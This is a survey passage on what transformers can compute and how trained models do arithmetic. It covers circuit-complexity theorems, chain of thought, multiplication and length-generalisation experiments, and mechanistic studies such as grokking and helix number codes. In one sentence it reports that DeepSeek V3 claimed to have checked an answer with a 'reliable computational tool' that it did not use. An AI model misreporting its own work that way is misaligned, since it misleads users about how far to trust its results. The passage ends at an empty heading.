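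Some papers claim more than the theorems support. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes transformers as "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", where parity means whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The claim rests on a 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn that covers only hard attention, where each head uses just the best-matching position, and ordinary attention under additional smoothness assumptions. Parity is in TC0, since threshold gates can count the ones.

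### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on sequential steps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem explicitly excludes this case. For the five cups, a model can write down the new arrangement after every shuffle, so each pass only has to apply one shuffle to the last arrangement, however long the series is.

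The same idea works for any algorithm. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer can imitate it by writing one token per step that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. On the next pass, the transformer finds the contents of the current cell by searching the earlier tokens for the machine's last visit to that cell.

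In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used a construction of this kind to show that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. They cannot solve more, because a computer can run the transformer in polynomial time. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) cites a related theorem by Li and colleagues that T intermediate tokens are enough to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time.

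What a transformer can compute depends heavily on how many tokens it writes. If that number grows only as log n for an input of length n, the transformer cannot go beyond the class L, whose problems need only about log n bits of working memory. Polynomially many tokens, however, can be more than a real model can write. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million tokens for an input of length 1,000, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example of a real context length. The theorems also assume that every token is correct. At a step accuracy of 0.999 with independent errors and no corrections, a chain of 1,000 steps is right only 37% of the time, which may partly explain why measured accuracy declines on long puzzles.

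Extra tokens add sequential steps only if their content depends on earlier results. Appending blank tokens to the prompt gives the model more room for parallel work but no more depth, so with polynomially many blanks it can still compute only functions in TC0. The blanks can help within that limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by London and Kanade showing that such "pause tokens" strictly increase what a constant-depth transformer can express.

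### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, feeding the vectors from each loop into the next, so it can take more steps on larger problems without writing anything. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the number of loops needed for tasks like the shuffled cups grows only as log n. Following 1,024 shuffles might then take a small multiple of ten loops, while a chain of thought that records every shuffle takes 1,024 written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows as log n can recognise every regular language, a family of problems that includes tracking shuffles of a fixed number of objects.

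These results assume that the loop carries forward a vector for every position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* considers models that carry only a bounded amount of information from one loop to the next, and finds that memory, rather than depth, then limits what they can compute. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so recording one arrangement takes seven bits. For a thousand cups it would take about 8,530 bits, so a state of 500 sixteen-bit numbers, which holds 8,000 bits, would be too small no matter how many loops the model ran.

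### Composing two functions

Peng and colleagues (2024) found a limit that doesn't depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. It concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the fathers of n people and the mothers of n men, and then asks for Ana's paternal grandmother. A single-layer transformer has only one chance to move information to the final position, where it produces the answer.

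The attention weights at that position depend on the question, which names Ana but not her father. The information that arrives from the list of mothers is therefore the same whoever Ana's father is, and has to be enough to answer the question for any of the n men. If each man's mother can be any of n women, this takes n log₂ n bits. Each of the H attention heads supplies a weighted sum of d numbers and one total weight, so at p bits per number the layer can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits. If

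H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

the layer must give wrong answers for some families. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, it can pass on 198,144 bits, which is too few once n exceeds about 14,350.

The argument assumes that the facts are in the prompt rather than in the weights, that the list is long, and that the network has only one layer. With a second layer the bound no longer applies, because the first layer can find Ana's father and the second can use his name to find his mother. A chain of thought also avoids the problem if the model writes the father's name first. Language models have dozens of layers, so this theorem can't explain why one gets a short two-step question wrong.

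Later work extends communication bounds to more layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites unconditional lower bounds for multi-layer decoders, the type of transformer that current language models use, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones. For any fixed number L, a decoder with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt's length to compose L functions in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar bounds for encoders, in which information flows both ways, would be a breakthrough because they would also imply new lower bounds for circuits.

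### The claim of "architectural impossibility"

Zhang goes much further than these theorems and attributes language models' failures at arithmetic and logic to "architectural impossibility", not to scale, training data or prompting. In Zhang's account, attention can identify an operation and its operands but cannot generate new values. The feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each position's vector separately, must produce the result but can only approximate it. In one of Zhang's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9, although both could correctly explain how to compare decimals.

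The circuit theorems don't predict this failure. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compare all pairs of digits at once and use the first pair that differs. Feed-forward layers can also carry out exact operations on digits. If s is the sum of two digits and an incoming carry, two ReLU units give the outgoing carry:

carry = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10).

The carry is exactly 0 for every whole-number sum s up to 9 and exactly 1 from 10 upwards, and the digit to write down is s − 10 × carry. A ReLU network cannot multiply real numbers of unlimited size exactly, because its output is piecewise linear, but multiplying digits needs only a table of 100 products. An AI agent has written an exact addition method into language models, which disproves the claim that no setting of the weights can add exactly.

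Zhang analyzes only models without tools or explicit reasoning steps. The paper accepts that written steps can expand what a transformer computes, but calls them "compensatory rather than curative". In the theorems, however, a network with the same weights goes from TC0 to P once it can read its own output. Zhang's examples better support the claim that training can teach a model to describe a method without teaching it to apply that method reliably.

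### Expressing a method and learning it

Proofs about expressive power show whether a transformer has weights that would solve a task. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, constructed a transformer that can execute any TC0 circuit described in its prompt. They chose its weights by hand, and the construction gives no reason to expect that gradient descent would find them. If a proof shows that no suitable weights exist, training cannot find them either, but a model may still learn a method that works at all the lengths anyone tests.

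Addition shows how weakly examples can constrain what a model learns. In a sum of random numbers, the two digits in a column add up to exactly 9 one time in ten, so the chance of ten such columns in a row at any given place is one in ten billion. A network that checked only the ten columns to the right of each digit for a carry would answer 0 to 99,999,999,999 + 1, but it would be wrong on fewer than one in a hundred million random 100-digit sums. Its training error would be almost the same as the exact method's, so gradient descent would barely favor one over the other.

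## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

The theorems don't establish which methods a transformer learns from examples. Researchers can study this by training small transformers from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know every example the model has seen, so they can test it on problems it has not seen. Outside researchers cannot do this for a commercial language model, because its training text is enormous and mostly secret. However, a small model trained on a single task may fail for reasons that do not apply to a large one.

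### Why ordinary training fails on multiplication

To write long multiplication as a formula, we number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. For the digit cₖ of the product, we add up every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and then add the carry from the column before:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁.

The last digit of ĉₖ is cₖ, and the remaining digits are the next carry, rₖ. For 47 × 36 this gives:

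| k | Digit products | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from the bottom up, is 1692. With two four-digit numbers, the digit c₃ depends on ten of the sixteen digit products, four of them directly and six through the carry.

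Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of those possible. They wrote the units digit first, so the model did not have to start with the digits that depend on the longest carries. When they trained it on questions and answers alone, it got under 1% of new products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

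They then trained the small model with "implicit chain of thought". At first, every training example included the written steps of long multiplication. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. This model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. A network of this size can therefore multiply four-digit numbers in its layers, but ordinary training did not produce the weights needed to do so. The test problems were no longer than those in training, so the result does not show that the model could multiply longer numbers.

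### How the successful model multiplies

Bai and colleagues traced how the successful model collects the digit products it needs. In the first layer, each head takes information from one pair of digits and stores it at the current position in the text. Before the model writes an output digit, heads in the second layer read from the positions that hold the relevant pairs. For c₂, these pairs include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. At the position of b₂, for example, one head has stored a₁ and b₁, and another has stored a₀ and b₂. The links from an output digit back to the input digits form what the researchers call an attention tree.

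An attention head can only store a weighted sum of the vectors for two digits, not their product. But these sums can form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster contains the same pattern of ten smaller clusters for the second digit. Later parts of the network can therefore tell which two digits were combined.

The model represents each digit n by a few waves, known as a Fourier code. One of them, (−1)ⁿ, separates even digits from odd ones. Another two, cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5), place the digit on a circle at an angle of 72n degrees. The digits 2 and 7 are both at 144 degrees, but the first wave separates them. Together, these three waves place the ten digits at the corners of a prism with pentagonal ends. This suits multiplication because adding 10 to a number changes neither its corner nor its last digit. The model that failed had no obvious pattern of this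 kind.

Under ordinary training, the model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost at once and c₂ later, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. The digit c₀ depends on only one product of digits and c₁ on three, and the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine c₇. A middle digit depends on many products, and the last digit of a sum is hard to predict if even one term is missing. Learning one more product therefore barely reduces the error, which probably explains why gradient descent gets stuck.

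To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues gave the model an extra training signal. They attached a simple output to heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉₖ, by adding a term to the quantity that training reduces:

total error = usual error + λ × (average squared error in ĉₖ),

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The two-layer model then reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. But the researchers had to know that ĉₖ was the quantity to predict, and they accept that this remedy is specific to multiplication.

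Their evidence that larger models have the same problem is weaker. The 12-layer model is still small, and they cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95% accuracy. Other researchers raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several training techniques, such as starting with short numbers and reversing the digits of the answer.

### Whether the layout causes the difficulty

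Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that a transformer has to combine distant digits to multiply only because we give it the numbers written in one line. If we arrange the digit products in a grid, as we do on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells. For example, 3 times 3 in binary is 11 times 11. The middle column of the grid contains two 1s, and the columns on either side contain one each. In the middle column, we write 0 and carry 1 to the left. The left column then also adds up to two, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The result is 1001, or 9.

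Wei trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell of a grid from its neighbours, and applied the update repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. The network was trained on numbers with two to six binary digits and made no errors on test numbers with up to 4,096 binary digits.

Three versions of a transformer, tested on the same grid, learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. The layout alone is therefore not enough, and Wei attributes the failure to the combination of layout and architecture.

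The setup also made the task much easier for the small network. The grid already contained every digit product, the training data showed the correct result of each update, and the program rounded every cell to a whole number after each step. The network only had to learn to shift and carry in binary. The shape-filling network of Courtois and colleagues similarly learned an exact method when its structure closely matched the algorithm. Wei therefore shows that a neural network can learn an exact rule for multiplication from short examples, but not that a language model, which reads numbers in a line, will do so.

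### Matching fragments of earlier calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an influential account of what models learn instead of an algorithm. They studied large language models of the time, so they did not know everything the models had read. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million small multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written steps. Training it long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps, did not help.

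To look for the cause, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. In 47 × 36, the part of the graph that produces the tens digit, 9, includes the products 42, 21 and 24 and the carry of 4. They counted how often such parts appeared in the additional training data. Parts from correctly solved problems appeared significantly more often than parts from failed ones. The researchers concluded that the models mostly match pieces of calculations from their training data. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps with at least one error, which also suggests that the models did not get these answers by working through the steps.

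The evidence from fragments is only correlational. Problems with many zeros, for example, may produce common fragments and also be easier for any method. Fragment matching may describe what GPT-3 learned from this training, but Bai and colleagues have since shown that a much smaller transformer can learn to assemble the right digit products.

Dziri and colleagues also derived a version of the pⁿ rule that allows for recovery from errors. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result returns to the right one with probability at most c. The accuracy s after n steps then satisfies

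sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)·sₙ₋₁ + c,

and on long problems it cannot stay above c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the limit is about 9%. The researchers assume that c is small because a model would recover only by chance. If a model checks its work and c rises to 0.09, the limit is 90%.

### Recombining familiar commands

The question of whether networks recombine what they have learned is older than language models. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump left twice" becomes "turn left, jump, turn left, jump". They tested 180 variants of recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

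| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", seen alone in training | 90.3% |
| New combinations with "jump", seen alone in training | 1.2% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on having seen an action in several commands. Turning left is also part of other training commands, such as "walk left", but jumping occurs only in "jump" itself. In the network's internal space, "run" was close to "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The command nearest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. Elman's network could place "boy" among similar words because it had seen them all in shared contexts, but "jump" shared no contexts with other commands. After Lake and Baroni added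 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 88.4%. This gradual improvement is more consistent with interpolation in a latent space than with a rule that applies to any verb.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that a follow-up with new arrangements of familiar words still found that the networks did not learn compositionally.

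Lake and Baroni, the original researchers, later largely solved the "jump" problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained transformers on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so the model had to work out each meaning from a few examples in its prompt. This reduced the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. In a separate test with invented words, a transformer with 1.4 million weights gave the answer required by the rules 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people.

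The new training did not help with longer action sequences in SCAN, where the error rate was still 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the combination of words is new. A network can therefore recombine words systematically while still interpolating between the tasks it was trained on. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* later used similar training and got good performance on colour and animal combinations that were missing from the examples in the prompt.

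### Functions outside the training mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on numbers instead of words. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. After training on a mixture of straight lines and waves, it could recognise which kind of function a prompt contained and predict its outputs well.

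The researchers tested the model on combinations of a line and a wave. For example, averaging y = 2x and y = cos(2πx) gives y = x + ½cos(2πx). The model made reasonable predictions if either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic ones if both contributed substantially. Its performance also depended on the frequency of the waves. In training, the frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 in a billion were below 0.01 or above 5. The model still handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on those that almost never appeared in training.

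The failure on mixed functions is evidence against the claim that networks interpolate. A weighted average of a line and a wave lies in the convex hull of the training functions, so a model that interpolated between those functions should have succeeded. The model seems instead to have used whichever kind of function from training fitted best. In another experiment, however, a model was trained on linear functions that used either two or all twenty of their inputs. For functions that used about four, its predictions were between those of models trained on only one kind.

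Yadlowsky and colleagues say they don't know whether these findings carry over to language. They tried to train a version that read the numbers as tokens, but it barely learned the task. It's also much less clear what would count as a family of functions, or a blend of two families, in ordinary text.

### Tasks that allow length generalisation

Length generalisation is success on problems longer than any in the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that small transformers achieve it on some tasks but not others. Models trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150 tokens. Models also generalised to longer inputs when sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a list without repeated symbols. They did not generalise on addition, copying a list with repeats,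 or parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones).

Copying a list shows why the tasks differ. If no symbol occurs twice, the model can search the original list for the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. This works for lists of any length. If the list contains only two different symbols, each occurs many times, so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

To predict which tasks will work, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language in which each line describes an operation that a transformer can carry out. Their restricted version, RASP-L, forbids loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer problems under three conditions:

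- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

For addition, they labelled matching digits with the same letter and wrote the answer from right to left, which made a short program possible. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer b1a9. When they trained models on numbers of more than 40 digits, most of the models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry passed through every digit.

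When the answer was written in the usual order, the labels helped on random sums but not on sums with very long carries. The models may have learned a shortcut, checking only a few columns for a carry. Zhou and colleagues then increased the share of long carries in the training data, and the models generalised with the usual order as well.

The conjecture is a useful guide, but it's hard to test strictly, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since large transformers with random weights may initially mix many computations chaotically. Huang and colleagues gave a more formal account in 2024, proving that length generalisation is possible for a broad family of tasks. Their proof assumes an idealised learner that favours simple solutions, and gradient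 descent may not behave that way.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that require running the same short program many times, including addition, parity and copying with repeats. Its looped transformers, which ran more loops on longer problems, generalised better than the baselines.

Another approach changes how the model represents position. Transformers usually add a position code to each token to indicate where it is in the text. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which give the same code to all digits with the same place value. In 4,657 + 2,345, the 7 and the 5 in the units column share a code, so the model can easily match them. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers of 100 digits and more. An earlier method needed training numbers of up to 40 digits to reach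 100, and its results depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Some of its models were almost perfect at 100 digits, while others got 0% at 90.

Both the letter labels and the Abacus codes mark which digits belong together. A person has solved that part of the problem in advance, but the model still has to learn from the examples how to add and carry.

### Chain of thought outside the training data

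Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether written steps help a model with unfamiliar problems. They trained transformers with 62,000 to three billion weights to perform two operations on short strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The first operation turns ABCD into NOPQ, and the second turns NOPQ into OPQN. The model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

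The models solved every problem that used a pair of operations from the training data. But after learning every pair except "move the first letter to the end, twice", they solved only 0.01% of problems with that pair. They wrote the correct intermediate string but then usually the wrong answer, apparently because they continued with a familiar pair. When models were trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the other, all their answers were right but all their intermediate strings were wrong. The order doesn't affect the answer, so these models could follow the steps they had learned and still get it right.

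Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often by adding or dropping letters to match the training length. Changing the format of the question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens reduced accuracy as well. The researchers concluded that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They saw similar trends when they trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same tasks.

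But the training data were very narrow. The models in the length test saw only strings of four letters, and Zhou and colleagues found that training on a single length prevents models from generalising to other lengths even in counting, where training on varied lengths works well. The models in the first test saw only three pairs of operations, while Lake and Baroni solved a similar recombination problem by training on many different tasks. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that the models quickly learned a new pair once it made up about 0.015% of the examples in further training.

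They also offer a theorem in support of their view. It limits the expected error on new problems to

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. But an upper limit does not show that the error must increase with Δ. If every test problem is longer than every training problem, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible error. The theorem is then compatible with anything from complete failure to a perfect score.

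Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings of letters lack the variety of natural language, and that they cannot measure Δ for commercial models because the training data are secret. Their experiments still show that a transformer can write plausible steps without learning the rule behind them. Whether a large model has learned the rule for a particular task depends partly on how varied its training examples were, and nobody can infer that variety from a small model trained on three pairs of operations.

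## How trained language models add and multiply: errors and internal mechanisms

Researchers can learn how a commercial model does arithmetic from its mistakes, even without its training data. If the model blends remembered answers, its wrong answers should be close to the correct ones, whereas if it follows a procedure and gets one step wrong, its answer should be exactly what the procedure gives with that error. Researchers who have the model's weights can also trace the calculation inside the network and alter it.

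### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues tested models on sums with up to 100 digits. The models had to reply with just the answer, although reasoning models such as GPT-5 can produce hidden steps first. The researchers sorted the wrong answers and found that most were of two kinds.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted by one or more places. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the second number one place to the right relative to the first gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

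A close-carry error is a missed or unneeded carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, the sums on either side of the point where carrying begins. In 352 + 268, the units add up to 10 and the answer is 620, but a model that misses the carry writes 610. In 352 + 267, the units add up to 9 and the answer is 619, but a model that carries anyway writes 629.

These two kinds of error explain 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

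The models' carrying errors cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a small misjudgement of size changes the digit to the left. This suggests that the models estimate, because someone who sometimes forgets to carry would forget as easily at 17 as at 10. The models also have to judge the carry early, because they write from left to right.

These misjudgements look largely independent of one another. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues chose problems with exactly 15 such columns, typically about 75 digits long, and excluded answers with other kinds of error. They then counted how many of these columns each model got past before its first carry error. The counts were often close to what the pⁿ rule predicts, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last such column.

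Misalignment depends on how a model groups digits into tokens. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left, was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter group was left over. Adding 99-digit numbers by hand is slightly harder than adding 98-digit ones, so this pattern comes from the input format and not from the arithmetic. The size of the shift also tends to match the size of the tokens. Gemini and Gemma, which seem to split numbers into single digits, usually shifted a number by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to use groups of three, tended to shift it by three. The models that use single digits misaligned numbers more often overall.

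A misaligned answer begins with the exact digits of a different sum. That looks less like a blend of remembered answers, which would be hard-pressed to produce exact digits, than like a working method for adding digits applied to the wrong columns. Even the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs made some errors, because it sometimes didn't run one or miscopied the result.

### Newer models and written steps

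Later models do much better, at least when they can write out their working. S. Anand's informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), consists of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and models can show their steps. In May 2025 the best models got six of the seven right, and none solved the last. In June 2026 Anand ran each question five times per model, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite only 10. The models seem to have worked without a calculator. DeepSeek V3's output in the first run included a claim that it had checked its answer with a "reliable computational tool", but Anand called this a hallucination.

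The comparison between the two years is weakest for the last product. Its exact value, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too large for JavaScript's ordinary numbers to store exactly, and the first run used a rounded value as the expected answer. A model that gave the exact product in May 2025 could therefore have been marked wrong. Anand later corrected the value but did not rerun the older models.

In November 2026 *Sketchpad* (2026), a paper about a small model built for exact arithmetic, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The OpenAI model ran with high reasoning effort, so it could write many steps, but the results table doesn't say whether it could also run code. It got 217 of 220 problems exactly right:

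| Problem | Digits per number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 10, 30 and 100 | 60 of 60 |
| Sums | 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Sums | 1,000 | 19 of 20 |
| Products | six lengths from 2 to 20 | 120 of 120 |

If errors in each column were independent and never corrected, a model would need to be about 99.995% accurate per column to get 95% of 1,000-digit sums right.

Models are much weaker without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right this way, but even the leading ones fail on five-digit products. The high scores on long numbers are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in a single forward pass, which is the part of the calculation researchers have studied most closely.

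### Finding a mechanism by changing activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes for a particular prompt, unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Even if researchers find a pattern in the activations, such as a number that rises with the sum, the model may not use it to compute the answer. To find out, they have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

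The main technique is activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran language models on pairs of unrelated prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" (answer 158) and "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). They then reran the first prompt, replacing a single component's activation with its activation from the second. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered to the calculation.

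In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When researchers replaced the activations of all other components with their averages, this circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

Patching shows where a network does a calculation but not how. To explain how, researchers need a hypothesis precise enough to predict the activations. They have come closest to this with a very small network.

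### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where 100 + 50 wraps round to 37 (150 − 113). The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest.

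The network learned to turn numbers into rotations. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, stored as a cosine and a sine, where k is the number of times the 113 numbers go round the circle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles with the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

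which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, the right answer to 100 + 50 (37) scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of this size go almost exactly once round the circle. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Added with equal weight, the five scores total 5 for 37 and only 1.4 for 45.

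To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, which reduced the network to guessing. When they kept the five and removed all the others from its final scores, its error fell by 70%. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers could predict most of the network's activity from a formula and then replace that activity with the formula's predictions.

Not every network learns this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. Even a complete explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another.

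### Sudden success after memorisation

Before it learned rotation, the network memorised its training pairs. It became accurate on the other pairs only much later, a delay known as grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that had to fill in missing entries in tables of operations. In the paper's most extreme example, division on a clock with 97 hours, the network got almost all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same on the missing entries.

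Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to look inside the network during the delay. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually developed the rotation method, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. After that, it lost the memorised answers and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

A likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights. Memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than the rotation method, so weight decay pushes the network towards rotation once both methods fit the data. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their most extreme example.

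The network has an interpolating fit both before and after it learns rotation, so we can't tell from the fit alone which method it uses. Networks don't always learn a rule with more training, either. Power and colleagues' networks learned to combine two shuffles of five objects, the operation behind the cup-tracking problem. But they only memorised the examples for x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, even when trained on 95% of the table.

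### Numbers on a helix

Some large language models represent numbers in a similar way to networks trained on tables of modular sums, although they don't train on such tables themselves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion weights add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

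They found that nine quantities describe most of what the models use to represent a number a when they add. One is a itself, which places the number on a line. The others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which place it on four circles. The circle with T = 10, for example, has the same position for 7, 17 and 27, so it records the last digit. A line and a circle together form a helix, like a coiled spring. The small multiplication model of Bai and colleagues used the same kind of waves for single digits.

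To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into GPT-J in place of the real activations. The real activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no useful effect.

They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used it to predict the positions of the other 20%, which worked well too. This is literally interpolation in a latent space. But it describes how the numbers are arranged, not how GPT-J learned to add them, since every number below 100 must have appeared in its training data.

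In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the same cosine formula as the small network, but they could not isolate this step.

Adding along the line alone would be simpler but much less reliable. Although the line fits the numbers closely, using it gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A tiny error on the line turns 57 into 58, but the two numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle for the last digit, which makes them harder to confuse.

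GPT-J's mistakes fit this description. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high, so the last digit was usually right and the number of tens was wrong. This happens because the model's scores rise and fall with a period of ten, which gives high scores to answers that are 10 away from the right one. Missed carries don't seem to explain the errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

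The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, which is by far the best of the three at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it probably uses a modified method.

### A bag of heuristics

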